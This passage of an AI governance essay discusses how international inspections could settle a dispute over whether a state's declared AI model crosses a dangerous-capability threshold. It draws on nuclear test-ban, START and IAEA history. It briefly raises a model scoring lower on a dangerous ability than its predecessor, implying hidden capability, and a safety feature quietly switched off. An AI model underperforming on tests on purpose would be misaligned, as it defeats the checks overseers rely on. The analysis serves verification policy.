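A might still hesitate to accuse B openly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not formally challenged a suspected violator that a great power protects. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, but that would not help here because B has declared the model and its computing activity is normal. A better rule would have the agency automatically retest any model that scored lower than its predecessor on a dangerous ability.

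The two states would also need to agree in advance on how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number had a scientific basis. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A and B could avoid a similar argument by deciding beforehand that, say, a score below 25% in a third country's retest would settle the question.

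Countries in a dispute might prefer to settle it privately. Under the first START treaty, a confidential commission of American and Soviet (later Russian) officials resolved several disputes about nuclear weapons, as Wasil and colleagues recount. But the commission could make decisions only when both sides agreed, and by January 2023 its successor had not met since October 2021. A private settlement would also leave other countries uninformed about a model that might endanger them.

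Even an answer that everyone believed might not settle the dispute. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* supports such an agency but observes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. Some facts are also much harder to check than others. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Brundage adds that a dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours. A could therefore accept that B's model was below the threshold on the day of the test and still fear what B would do with it the following week.
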